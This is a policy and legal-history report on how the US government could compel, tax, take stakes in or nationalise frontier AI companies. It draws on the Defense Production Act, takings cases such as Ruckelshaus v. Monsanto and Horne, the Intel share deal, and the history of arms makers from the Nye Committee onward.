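The surviving priority powers in the Defense Production Act let the president require any company capable of the work to accept a defence contract and fill it before its other orders. They also let him allocate materials, services and facilities. In March 2020 President Trump used these powers to order General Motors to make ventilators, and the government agreed to pay about $489 million for 30,000 of them. The powers expire unless Congress extends them, which it has done many times. The extension passed in 2018 ran until 30 September 2025,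 so any order after that date depends on a later extension. Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026 depended on the powers being available. A company that receives an order should first check that they are in force.

The government's rules for priority orders under the Defense Production Act let a supplier refuse if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that both exceptions apply, because its limits on military use are part of its usual terms and it does not sell a Claude trained without refusals. The government could answer that the Act covers anyone capable of doing the work, and that the government can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic's argument looks stronger against an order to train a new model than against an order to keep supplying an existing one.

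The power to allocate facilities might be more dangerous to AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the government could use it to claim so much computing capacity that nobody outside a state project could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as nationalisation without a transfer of ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is disputed whether the government could do this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The Act also allows control of the civilian market only for scarce materials essential to national defence.

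An AI company that lost its rented computers this way might receive nothing. In Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output during the First World War, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court refused the customer compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. By the same reasoning, the government would pay a data centre's owner for its use but owe nothing to a tenant such as OpenAI or Anthropic for the lost capacity. The tenant could not easily sue the owner either, because the Act protects suppliers that break other contracts to comply with an order.

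### Model weights as property

Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto is the closest the Supreme Court has come to deciding whether the government must pay for model weights. Anyone selling a pesticide had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. The agency wanted to use the data to evaluate competitors' products and to publish some of it.

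The Court ruled that trade secrets are property under the takings clause, since a company can sell them or put them in a trust and their value depends on keeping others out. Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law promised when the company submitted each set of data. From October 1972 to September 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. Before that period the law made no such promise, and afterwards it stated how the agency might use the data. Monsanto had no claim for data from either of those periods, because it had submitted the data voluntarily to sell its products.

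Trade secrecy is the main legal protection for model weights (Musser 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*). Copyright requires a human author, but weights come from a mathematical process. Patents cover specific inventions, while progress in AI comes mostly from better data, more computing and practical know-how. If a court followed *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which treated trade secrets as property under the Takings Clause, the government would have to pay for weights it seized.

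The compensation for taking a model's weights would probably depend on who got to use them. If the Pentagon copied Claude's weights and kept them secret, Anthropic could go on selling Claude to everyone else and might lose little more than its small government sales. If the Pentagon gave the weights to a competitor or published them, customers could get elsewhere much of what they now pay Anthropic for. The government's cheapest lawful course may therefore be to copy the weights, keep them secret and leave the company alone.

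Companies can weaken their claims to compensation by handing over models without a written promise of confidentiality. Any company that gives the government early access under the voluntary arrangement of June 2026 should insist on an explicit promise that officials will not share the weights or use them for other purposes. Regulators have the opposite interest, and Musser suggests that a law requiring companies to submit information in return for a licence should not promise secrecy, so that officials can publish the information if public safety requires it.

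Scholars disagree about whether the Constitution allows the government to make a company give up its property in return for a licence. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court treated a licence to sell a dangerous pesticide as a benefit to which the government may attach conditions, but treated selling raisins as an ordinary right. Much would depend on whether judges thought selling a frontier model was more like selling pesticides or selling raisins. Companies that describe their own models as dangerous make the pesticide comparison easier.

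The courts have decided few cases of this kind. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend a California law on disclosing training data, because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secret. xAI has appealed. Musser also notes that the government sometimes owes nothing for property it takes in an emergency. In 1952 the Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies after the US Army destroyed their depots in Manila to keep them from the Japanese. If the government ordered a company to delete weights that spies were about to steal, it would probably rely on that case.

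### Closing a whole field to private owners

Congress went furthest with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the federal government the only owner of fissionable material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it in quantity. The Act also cancelled patents on producing this material or using it in weapons, and set up a process for compensating the inventors. In 1953 the government paid the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues $300,000 for their patent on slowing neutrons, much less than they had asked for.

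The Act cost the owners little because the government had built almost all the plants itself during the war, so there was hardly any private industry to buy out. Closing frontier AI to private owners would mean buying out OpenAI and Anthropic, together worth nearly $3 trillion in December 2026, and the AI businesses of Google, Meta and SpaceX. Congress also relaxed the state monopoly fairly soon, allowing companies to own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964.

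The secrecy rules in the 1946 Act might be easier to copy than the state monopoly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. Mark and Scher's main legal worry is freedom of speech, because stopping researchers from publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, so Congress could restrict the release of a model more easily than the publication of a paper. They also think either restriction would need a new act of Congress.

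### Orders that leave the owners in place

The government can do great harm to a company without owing it compensation, as long as it does not take over the property. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to war industries. The Supreme Court denied the owners compensation in 1958, noting that the government had never occupied the mines. The coal operators of 1943, by contrast, had a claim because the government had taken possession of their mines.

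Export orders can also cause losses that the government does not compensate. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for technology that affects national security or foreign policy, and the department can do so by letter, with immediate effect. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in 2025 after the department required a licence for a chip designed for China, and the government did not compensate it. Anthropic would have had little chance of compensation for the 19 days in 2026 when the department's order kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Courts judging such claims consider how much value the owner lost, whether the owner could reasonably have relied on the old rules, and how closely the measure resembles an outright seizure. A claim over a short restriction on products already subject to export law would probably fail on all three.

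A procurement ban gives a company even less claim to payment, because nobody has a right to sell to the government. The company can only ask a court to lift the ban, as Anthropic did in its two cases, with mixed success.

An official who wants control of a company must find hundreds of billions of dollars to buy it but can use these powers to restrict it without paying compensation. The government will therefore usually prefer restriction, even where buying the company would be better for the public.

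### Shares in return for money or permission

The government can avoid the takings clause if the company agrees to a deal. In October 2026 Mint reported 43 federal deals since January 2025 that involved shares, or warrants to buy them later, at a total cost of about $30 billion. At least 16 were with companies in metals, minerals and other natural resources, 14 were in semiconductors and nine were in quantum computing. Most of the quantum deals had yet to close. Analysts told the newspaper that the legal authority for many of the deals was untested.

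The largest of these deals was with Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired 433.3 million new Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, when the market price was $24.80. The $8.9 billion purchase price came from federal grants and contract money that Intel was already due to receive, so the company gave up shares for money it had expected to get without doing so. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also has a warrant for another 5% of the shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's holding in its own manufacturing business falls below 51%. This gives Intel a reason not to sell its factories.

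The public has done very well so far from the government's stake in Intel, which was worth about $41 billion in October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion. The two officials who ran the chip subsidy programme under President Biden objected that turning grants into shares puts Intel at a disadvantage against foreign competitors whose governments ask for nothing in return.

Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, thinks some of the criticism of the Intel deal is exaggerated, but would prefer the government to take golden shares in AI companies. A golden share carries special rights but little or no financial stake, so the government would keep the control without the financial risk. It got one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. The president can veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh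 or production abroad. The government paid nothing for the share, because the foreign takeover needed its permission. It would have similar leverage over an AI company that wanted to sell a large stake to a foreign investor.

A golden share in an AI company could be limited to a few decisions, such as transferring model weights abroad or selling the company to a foreign buyer. That would place little burden on the owners and address a real security concern. A general veto over releases would be far more intrusive, and a president could use it to punish a company for its politics.

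Shareholders who dislike such a deal may have no remedy. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion and demanded nearly 80% of its shares in return. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued for tens of billions of dollars. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares, but awarded nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shareholders would have lost everything. Two years later an appeals court threw out the claim, ruling that only AIG could bring it. AIG's board had already decided not to sue.

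OpenAI has discussed offering the government 5% of its shares. If its board agreed under pressure, the AIG case implies that shareholders might be unable to challenge the deal, even if the government had no authority to make it. Shareholders should ask the board to explain what the company would get in return and to put the terms to a vote.

### Is the 50 per cent share tax a tax or a taking?

The U.S. Senate text of Sanders's bill calls its 50 per cent share transfer an excise tax, which is a tax on an activity, here running a large AI business. If a court agreed, the government would owe the owners nothing. If the court ruled it a taking, the government would owe them the value of the shares, which Sanders puts at $7 trillion. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge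 the bill as unconstitutional.

In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), the law review article on which the bill draws, Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend the idea by arguing that every tax takes property without paying for it, and that a tax does not have to be in cash. In Leonard v. Earle (1929), the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax from oyster packers in oyster shells. They also argue that issuing new shares leaves every old share in its owner's hands and merely reduces its value. The idea has an economic parallel in the 21% corporate income tax, which the economist Dean Baker has compared to a 21% partnership in which the government shares in a company's profits and, through deductions, in its losses.

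The law professor Ilya Somin makes the opposite case in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026). Somin argues that calling a confiscation a tax does not make it one, because otherwise the government could take half of anyone's house by calling it a tax payable in land. The bill is also meant to give the government control, and controlling how property is used is a large part of owning it. Somin thinks Trump's method of pressing companies to hand over shares is also open to legal objections, but is less obviously unconstitutional.

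The raisin case is the biggest obstacle for the bill. In Horne, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) considered a federal order that made growers set aside 47% of their crop for the government in one season and 30% in the next. Eight of the nine justices found that this was a taking. According to Justia's *Horne v. Dep't of Agriculture* (2015), the Court reasoned that the growers handed over actual raisins, and their share of any proceeds did not change that. The Court said the Maryland tax was different because, under state law, the oysters had belonged to Maryland before anyone caught them.

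That explanation weakens the best precedent for a tax in kind. The bill's description of AI as a public resource doesn't strengthen the case for such a tax, because no law gives the state ownership of what people write.

Supporters of a tax paid in shares can still reasonably argue that shares differ from raisins. A raisin grower has to give up particular goods, but shares of the same class are interchangeable, and people often treat listed shares as equivalent to cash. Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that no court has tested whether this difference makes such a tax acceptable. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, whose shares do not trade on an exchange, and weaker still for special shares like the two that elect Anthropic's directors.

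The present Supreme Court would probably treat the transfer as a taking, mainly because it includes the voting rights. The Court would then probably strike the tax down rather than order a $7 trillion payment that Congress never intended to make.

Congress could reduce this risk by setting the tax as a sum of money and letting companies choose to pay it in shares. But a tax of half the company's value would then look like a tax on owning property, which is a "direct" tax, and the Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population. The Washington Times (2026) published this objection to another Sanders proposal, his wealth tax on individuals. If a direct tax raised $7 trillion, a state with 2% of the population would have to provide $140 billion of it, even if it had no AI companies. Dividing the tax that way would be unworkable, so a ruling that it was direct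 would end it.

Excise taxes are exempt from this rule and only need to be uniform across the country, a requirement the courts have interpreted generously. In United States v. Ptasynski (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the 1980 windfall tax on crude oil, even though the tax exempted some Alaskan oil. Congress can therefore single out one industry that has made exceptional gains. From 1916 Congress taxed companies on the value of their capital stock, and in 1925 the Supreme Court accepted this as an excise on doing business. That is the best precedent for a tax based on a company's value, but the rate then was about 0.1%, compared with 50% in Sanders's bill.

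Moore v. United States (2024) points the other way, but did not settle the question. Charles and Kathleen Moore had to pay $14,729 in tax on their share of an Indian company's profits, which it had never paid out to them. The Supreme Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two because the company had earned the income. The majority expressly declined to decide whether Congress could tax holdings, wealth or net worth. Four justices indicated in separate opinions that Congress cannot tax a gain as income until someone has received it. They would probably oppose a tax on the value of AI shares, which would then need the votes of all five other justices to survive.

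Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax is likely to resemble a property tax economically, even if it is legally an excise. A cash tax on AI revenue would avoid both constitutional problems, as the oil tax did. At 10%, it would raise about $13 billion a year from OpenAI and Anthropic at their autumn 2026 sales rates, or $38 per American. It would not give the public any votes in the companies.

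## How American arms makers stayed private

Congress has always been free to build or buy its own arms industry, provided that it paid. In 1936 four of the seven members of a Senate committee recommended that the government make most of its own weapons, and in 1969 one of the country's best-known economists proposed buying out the largest contractors. Neither plan became law. During the Second World War, the government paid for most of the new arms factories but left companies to run them. The companies stayed private but lost much of their control over prices, records and customers.

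### The Nye Committee's case for state factories

In April 1934 the Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, to investigate the arms trade and consider a state monopoly on making weapons. Many Americans believed that arms makers, the "merchants of death", had pushed the country into the First World War. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the committee found ample evidence of large war profits but little evidence of a conspiracy.

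The strongest evidence concerned warships. The Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) lists profits, based on the companies' own figures, of 22% to 37% on cruisers that three private shipyards built for the Navy, and 58% on one order for armour plate. When the Navy asked for bids on two cruisers in 1929, each of the three big yards bid for one ship and won one. The shipbuilders also admitted raising their prices in 1933 because the Navy had so much work to give out.

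The senators could compare these prices with those of government factories. Early studies estimated that building a cruiser in the Navy's own yards cost about $2 million less than the private price in 1927. In 1926 an army arsenal in Philadelphia offered shells at about half the price that one private steelmaker asked. Over the following decade, the arsenal's price was lower than every steel company's on 35 of the 71 items it bid for, or 48 if the cost of inspecting private work is included.

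Congress had already tried to limit profits by law. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 (U.S. Congress, 1934) made builders of naval ships and aircraft repay any profit above 10% of the contract price and open their books to inspectors. It also reserved every second new warship of most types for government yards and a tenth of naval aircraft for government factories, although the president could waive both of these quotas.

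The profit limit was easy to avoid. Suppose a yard charges $10 million for a ship that costs $8 million to build. Its $2 million profit is $1 million over the limit, and it owes the Treasury that excess. If it can move $1 million of overheads from its commercial work onto the ship's accounts, the recorded profit falls to $1 million and it owes nothing. The committee found that shipbuilders and their suppliers had met soon after the Act passed to agree on how to count costs. The Treasury would not see the figures for three or four years, and checking them properly would have meant auditing all of a yard's commercial work as well. The committee concluded that no effective limit existed.

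All seven senators wanted at least strict regulation. Nye and three Democrats recommended that the government own enough plants to make all its warships, armour plate, shells and gun forgings, as well as the army's powder, rifles, pistols and machine guns. They argued that companies would evade any regulation, and that controlling their foreign sales closely enough would amount to managing the companies anyway. They saw no new principle in the government building all its warships, since it already built half of them.

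The other three senators expected towns with state factories to press for orders whether or not the country needed the weapons. They also feared that a state monopoly, with no private makers to call on, would fall short in a war unless the government kept oversized plants running in peacetime at great expense. The second objection was stronger, because the first also applies to private factories, whose workers vote too.

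The US government could have afforded to make its own arms. In February 1936 the United Press Association reported an official estimate that the government could equip itself to make all its ships, aircraft, small arms and powder for $47 million, or a little over $1 billion in today's money. The plan was cheap because the government would build factories instead of buying companies. A government that wanted its own frontier AI model could also build one from scratch instead of buying OpenAI, but it would still have to attract the researchers.

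Nye's majority exempted only aircraft from its proposal to nationalise arms production, because planes and engines were "still rapidly developing arts". Even senators who thought private arms makers a danger to peace did not trust the state to keep up with the fastest-moving technology. The same reasoning would favour leaving AI companies private for now.

The inquiry ended abruptly after Nye suggested, early in 1936, that the late President Woodrow Wilson had withheld information from Congress before the country entered the war. Wilson's fellow Democrats were furious, and the Senate cut off the committee's money. Congress passed neutrality laws that restricted arms sales to countries at war, but it did not nationalise the arms factories.

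### State factories under private managers

When the government began to rearm in 1940, it needed far more factories than companies were willing to build. According to Duncan's (2017) review of the historian Mark Wilson's book *Destructive Creation* (2016), business leaders remembered the taxes and seizures of the First World War, and the Nye hearings after it, and hesitated to take part. A company that built a bomber plant also risked being left with an empty building when peace came.

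The government removed that risk by paying for the plants. The country spent about $25 billion on industrial facilities during the war, and the government paid two-thirds of it, according to White's *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*. A new federal agency, the Defense Plant Corporation, spent about $7 billion, mostly on factories that it then leased to companies. By the end of the war it owned 10% to 12% of the country's industrial capacity. Plants in which the corporation invested produced 96% of American synthetic rubber, 90% of magnesium and 71% of aircraft and aircraft engines, according to the journal American Affairs.

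This was one of the largest extensions of state ownership in American history, measured by who owned the buildings, but the companies kept their shares, patents, managers and design teams. Their position was also safe by the logic of the obsolescing bargain, because a company that runs the government's factory has sunk little of its own money into it. However, the government could replace the operator when the lease ended.

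### Recovering war profits

Congress taxed wartime profits above a normal level, which companies could calculate from either their pre-war earnings or their invested capital. The top rate of this excess profits tax reached 95%. Duncan notes that large companies such as General Motors and the chemical maker DuPont still found ways to reduce their tax bills.

The tax did not stop the government from overpaying, and a court case over First World War contracts showed how little the government could do about it afterwards. Bethlehem Steel had earned an average of 22% over cost on the ships it built under those contracts. The government sued, arguing that it had agreed to the prices only because it was desperate for ships. In February 1942 the Supreme Court refused to reduce Bethlehem's profits and left the problem to Congress. Ten weeks later Congress passed the first Renegotiation Act.

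Renegotiation let officials review what a company had earned on war work and demand the return of any profit they judged excessive. From 1944 the law told them to consider the company's efficiency, the risk it had taken, how much of its capital came from the public and what it had contributed to the war. The law set no fixed profit percentage, which was an improvement on the 1934 cap, under which a contractor that reduced its costs could have to hand the savings to the Treasury. But it gave officials great discretion, and many owners hated it.

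*Time* reported that in one wartime year the War Department reviewed $18.5 billion of contracts held by 1,658 companies and recovered $1.87 billion, almost two-thirds of it through lower prices on future deliveries. Over the whole war, renegotiation reduced the companies' average profit before tax from 18.5% of sales to 10.8%, according to *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010), an earlier article by Wilson.

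These figures overstate what the owners lost, because the excess profits tax would have taken most of the money anyway. Lincoln Electric, a Cleveland maker of welding equipment, had to refund $3.25 million of its 1942 profits, but after tax the refund cost the company only about $600,000.

In *Lichter v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two against contractors who argued that the Renegotiation Act was unconstitutional. One of the cases concerned a Cincinnati building firm that had signed four of its nine subcontracts before the Act existed. The Court reasoned that a country that could conscript soldiers could also limit their suppliers' profits, and noted that manufacturers had a much better assurance of a fair return than soldiers did.

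This is a strong precedent for recovering profits from AI companies' military contracts in a major war, even retrospectively. It is a much weaker precedent for claiming their other income, because the Court relied on Congress's power to raise and equip armies. Renegotiation would recover almost nothing from Anthropic, which sells very little to the government.

### The campaign for the credit

During the war, business leaders worried that a successful war effort would convince the public that the state could run industry. The National Association of Manufacturers ran a "Production for Victory" tour in 1942, and companies paid for radio advertisements presenting the weapons as a triumph of free enterprise. *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II*, published by Wilson's own university, UNC Charlotte, describes an aggressive campaign that played up the companies'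 part and dismissed the government's. Wilson thinks the campaign helped shape the postwar settlement by making it seem natural for the factories to pass to private owners.

Duncan is not fully convinced. Trade unions ran a rival campaign that credited workers, the "merchants of death" label came back, and Congress taxed and renegotiated profits throughout the war. The Republicans gained seats in the 1942 elections, but voters had other reasons to be unhappy with the government that year. The business campaign may have mattered less than the lack of any organised group that wanted the government to keep the plants.

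The government sold many of its wartime plants cheaply. The Geneva steelworks in Utah had cost it about $200 million. In 1946 U.S. Steel, which had run the plant during the war, bought it and its stocks of materials for $47.5 million. The public sometimes benefited from these cheap sales. The government sold aluminium plants to Reynolds and Kaiser instead of Alcoa, the only American producer before the war, and so gave Alcoa two competitors.

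Thorpe's *Appendix 3.3* lists several aircraft factories that the US government still owned in 1950, including one in Fort Worth, Texas. The Air Force still owns the Fort Worth plant, where Lockheed Martin assembles the F-35 fighter. Factories staffed by government workers fared worse. Springfield Armory, which had made the army's rifles since the 1790s, closed in 1968, and the Navy's own yards stopped building new ships at about the same time. Wilson dates the faster move to private production to Robert McNamara's time as defence secretary, from 1961 to 1968. The closures also ended the government production that the Nye Committee had used as a benchmark for private prices.

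Profit control faded too. In 1951, during the Korean War, Congress set up a Renegotiation Board independent of the departments that bought the weapons. The law behind it was temporary, but Congress kept extending it. *Causes of Excessive Profits on Defense and Space Contracts*, by the federal auditors at GAO, counts 4,572 findings of excessive profit by June 1974, worth $1.23 billion in total. That is less than 3% of military procurement in 1967 alone, which was $44.6 billion according to Aronowitz's *Practices and Procedures Under the Renegotiation Act of 1951* (1970). The board cleared most filings without investigation. The threat of a review may have kept prices down, but nobody could measure that.

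Congress let the board's powers lapse in 1976 and closed it in 1979. The 1934 profit cap, dormant for decades, then came back into force (GAO, 1980). It applied to contracts of just over $10,000, so it covered small suppliers that had never faced a profit limit. GAO called it "outdated, inequitable, and unworkable", and Congress repealed it in 1981.

### Galbraith's proposal

In November 1969, when the Vietnam War had made arms makers unpopular again, the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in the New York Times Magazine that the largest weapons companies were already public in all but name. They sold nearly everything to the Pentagon, often worked in its factories, and relied on its advance payments for cash. He thought calling them private mainly let them lobby and avoid the rules that public bodies must follow.

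He wanted the Treasury to give shareholders government bonds in exchange for their shares, at a market price from well before the takeover, and to appoint the directors. The plan covered only large companies that specialised in weapons. Shareholders would have lost little, so the proposal was closer to a compulsory purchase than to the Sanders bill.

Galbraith's description was hard to dispute. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who joined the Treasury that year, had written in 1968 that the Pentagon and its main suppliers were coming to resemble each other. But unlike Galbraith, he concluded that the government should interfere less in how contractors worked and bring more companies into the market. Another objection was that new owners would not change what the Pentagon ordered. A state arms company would still seek the next contract, as Nye's three opponents had warned. Galbraith had a better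 case on openness, since a public corporation would have found it harder to hide its costs or pay for political campaigns.

The proposal had no way of becoming policy. Richard Nixon's Republican administration opposed public ownership, and the Democrats who most distrusted the Pentagon focused on cutting weapons programmes and exposing overspending. Lockheed, the largest contractor, was also in serious financial trouble, so the government would have taken on its losses by buying it.

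In 1971 the United States rescued the arms maker Lockheed without taking ownership of it. Rolls-Royce, which was supplying the engines for Lockheed's TriStar airliner, had collapsed, putting the engines in doubt. Britain nationalised the engine business, while the US Congress guaranteed up to $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed, a measure that passed the Senate by one vote. The government never had to pay the banks, and it collected fees for the guarantee. But the public had carried the risk of failure, and the gain from Lockheed's recovery went to its shareholders.

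### Two countries that did nationalise

France nationalised much of its arms industry in August 1936, two months after Nye's report. The Popular Front, a coalition of the left under Léon Blum, had promised to do so when it won that spring's election. The state merged most airframe makers into six regional companies, in which it held a majority, and took over several tank and gun factories. It compensated the owners and let some of them stay on as managers. The aircraft makers Marcel Bloch and Henry Potez each managed one of the new companies. Most aircraft engine production stayed private.

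French aircraft output stayed low for two years while the new companies reorganised, then rose quickly in 1939. Historians disagree about how much nationalisation contributed to the low output or the later rise, because the government did not place very large orders until 1938.

Britain's Labour government nationalised the country's main aircraft and missile makers in 1977, combining them into British Aerospace, and put most shipbuilders, including the warship yards, into a second state company. It paid the owners in government bonds, based on their companies' value in the six months to February 1974, with no adjustment for the three years of very high inflation that followed. Several owners took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against them in 1986, holding that a state may pay less than full market value when it nationalises companies.

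American owners had better legal protection, since the Fifth Amendment would have entitled them to their companies' value on the day of the taking. The political difference probably mattered more. In France and Britain, a party or coalition that had promised nationalisation won a parliamentary majority and could pass the law. In the United States, neither main party ever adopted the idea, and a bill would have needed the approval of both houses and the president. The American government could also choose among several large companies, whereas many French aircraft makers were small workshops and the British ones depended on state money to launch new aircraft.

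Margaret Thatcher's government ended state ownership of British Aerospace by selling about half the company in 1981 and the rest in 1985. It kept a golden share, which still limits foreign control of the company, now BAE Systems. The government had decided that it could protect national security with a few veto rights, without owning the business.

### Buybacks, pay and shares since 2025

In August 2025, days after the Intel deal, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the Pentagon was thinking about taking stakes in defence contractors. He told CNBC that Lockheed Martin was "basically an arm of the US government" because it earned 97% of its revenue from the government. Lockheed's own figure for direct sales to the US government was 73%. Lutnick was repeating Galbraith's argument, though the administration had no sympathy for Galbraith's politics.

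Two deals fit this thinking. In July 2025 the Pentagon had already agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines the rare earths used in magnets for weapons. In January 2026 it agreed to invest $1 billion in the missile-motor business of L3Harris, a large contractor, in return for securities convertible into shares. The L3Harris investment should help the company expand when missiles are scarce. But it also gives the Pentagon a financial interest in one of the few companies competing for its rocket-motor orders, and rivals may doubt that it will award those orders fairly.

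President Trump went further on 7 January 2026 with an executive order on contractors' dividends, share buybacks and pay. He and his defence secretary had spent weeks attacking what they called "massive" payouts on social media, as Wiley Rein's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Aimed At Limiting Stock Buy Backs* recounts. The order, in the Federal Register's *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), set out this procedure:

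- Within 30 days, and continuously afterwards, the defence secretary was to identify contractors that were performing badly, investing too little or producing too slowly while paying money to shareholders.
- A contractor on the list would have 15 days in which to offer a plan approved by its board.
- If the plan was not good enough, the secretary could use the contract's own penalties or the Defense Production Act.
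- Within 60 days, the secretary was to start adding clauses to new contracts that ban buybacks and dividends during poor performance and tie executives' bonuses to deliveries instead of short-term financial results. He could also freeze executives' basic salaries, apart from inflation.

The opening of the order sounds much harsher, declaring that contractors may not pay dividends or buy back shares at all until they can deliver a superior product on time and on budget. But the sections that follow give officials no direct way to enforce a general ban, and limit them to what existing law allows. The order works mainly through new contract clauses, which a company accepts by signing. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the order leaves its key terms undefined and sets no measures of performance, so the secretary has wide discretion to decide which contractors have failed.

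There is a fair public argument for letting officials stop dividends at arms makers they declare slow. Taxpayers fund most of these companies' work, and money paid to shareholders cannot go to new production lines. But investors who cannot count on dividends will want a higher return before they put money into arms factories, which could leave the country with less capacity. Officials could also use this power to punish a company for other reasons.

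The new clauses would seemingly apply to any AI company that signs a Pentagon contract. OpenAI and Anthropic do not pay dividends, so the rules on pay would matter more to them. Alphabet does pay dividends, but unlike Lockheed it could turn down Pentagon work. Its Google division's agreement is worth up to $200 million, about as much as Alphabet took in every three and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. Compact's *Nationalize the Defense Industry* revives the old proposal for full government ownership, arguing that the conflicts of interest Nye exposed have since become more entrenched.

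### What the contractors gave up

A company that is the only maker of a weapon cannot charge whatever the Pentagon would be willing to pay. Since 1962 it has had to certify its costs on large contracts awarded without competition, and to refund money if the figures were wrong. When the government agrees to cover a contractor's costs, the law limits the added fee to 15% of the estimated cost for research and 10% for most other work. A dedicated Pentagon agency has audited contractors since 1965, and it can question a charge for travel or an executive's salary. The Nye Committee had thought that such intrusive oversight would be too expensive.

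The government has also tightened secrecy. In the 1930s, according to the Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936), the War Department encouraged companies to sell modern weapons abroad because it cared more about keeping them in business than about protecting secrets. Now contractors need permission to export weapons, security clearances for staff on classified work, and special arrangements if foreigners own a large part of the company. Their researchers often cannot publish what they learn.

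The greatest concession was to depend on one customer. A contractor that loses the Pentagon's favour cannot find another customer to replace it, because even sales to allies need Washington's approval. The dependence is partly mutual, since the Pentagon has few alternative suppliers and cannot easily let one fail. The government therefore has reason to keep a failing contractor in business, as it did with Lockheed, but little reason to buy it.

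For most AI companies the same bargain would cost more and achieve less. In 2024 profit was about 8% of sales at Lockheed and 29% at Alphabet, so applying the Pentagon's pricing rules to all of Alphabet's business would cost its owners far more than the rules cost Lockheed's. Applying the rules only to military work would cost AI companies little and might satisfy officials who want reliable service, but it would not address objections to the fortunes that the companies' owners are making from private customers. The arms makers could answer complaints about profiteering by opening their government contracts to auditors because nearly all their profits came from those contracts.

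## The contractors' methods and the evidence that they worked

American arms makers accepted audits and limits on their profits, but they also sought support in Congress and the Pentagon by spreading subcontracts across the country, hiring former officials, and paying for lobbyists and election campaigns. These methods have helped to keep weapons programmes funded, though less reliably than many people believe. It is much less clear that the methods kept the companies private.

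### Spreading the work

Political engineering means placing a programme's subcontracts and jobs in many electoral districts so that legislators have reason to defend it. In *Defense Power Games* (1990), the Pentagon analyst Spinney explains why this practice can be hard to resist. He pairs it with "front loading", in which officials ask for a little money to start a weapon and play down what it will cost later.

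The Pentagon planned its spending five years ahead, while Congress approved it one year at a time. Planners assumed that budgets would grow faster than in the past, that most of the growth could go to new weapons, and that each weapon would become cheaper as factories made more of it. These assumptions let them start many programmes with a small sum for each. When Congress provided less than planned, the Pentagon usually slowed production instead of cancelling programmes, and slower production raised the price of each weapon. By the time the real cost was clear, contractors had hired workers in dozens of states, and those workers' members of Congress had a reason to keep funding the programmes.

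This turns the obsolescing bargain around, because the government supplies most of the money and the contractor's position improves as the work goes on.

In December 1982 John Lehman, the Navy secretary, told a seminar that it was already too late to stop the build-up to 600 ships, because "we front-loaded" the budget. He was partly right. The Navy came close to 600 ships in 1987, but Congress gave the Pentagon $286 billion that year instead of the $401 billion the Pentagon had planned, and the fleet soon began to shrink.

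The B-1 bomber shows how contractors used a supplier network to lobby Congress. The programme built 100 aircraft for $28 billion and involved 5,200 companies in 48 states, according to the journalist Nick Kotz in *The Chesapeake Bay Goose Hunt, the Beautiful Secretary*. In 1975 Air Force officers and executives from the manufacturer, Rockwell, met at the Pentagon to assign each member of Congress to the person most likely to persuade them. They assigned Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee to the lobbyist for Avco, which hoped for up to $1 billion of work building the wings in Nashville. They kept tally sheets of past and expected votes, with the assignments in code. Federal law bars officials from lobbying Congress in this way.

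Kotz also explains that the method spread in the 1970s because contractors needed the support of many more members of Congress. Reforms had weakened the committee chairmen who used to settle military contracts among themselves.

The campaign did not stop President Carter from cancelling production of the B-1 in 1977. President Reagan, who had promised voters a stronger military, revived the bomber in 1981. The subcontractors' allies in Congress probably made this easier, but the revival still required a change of president.

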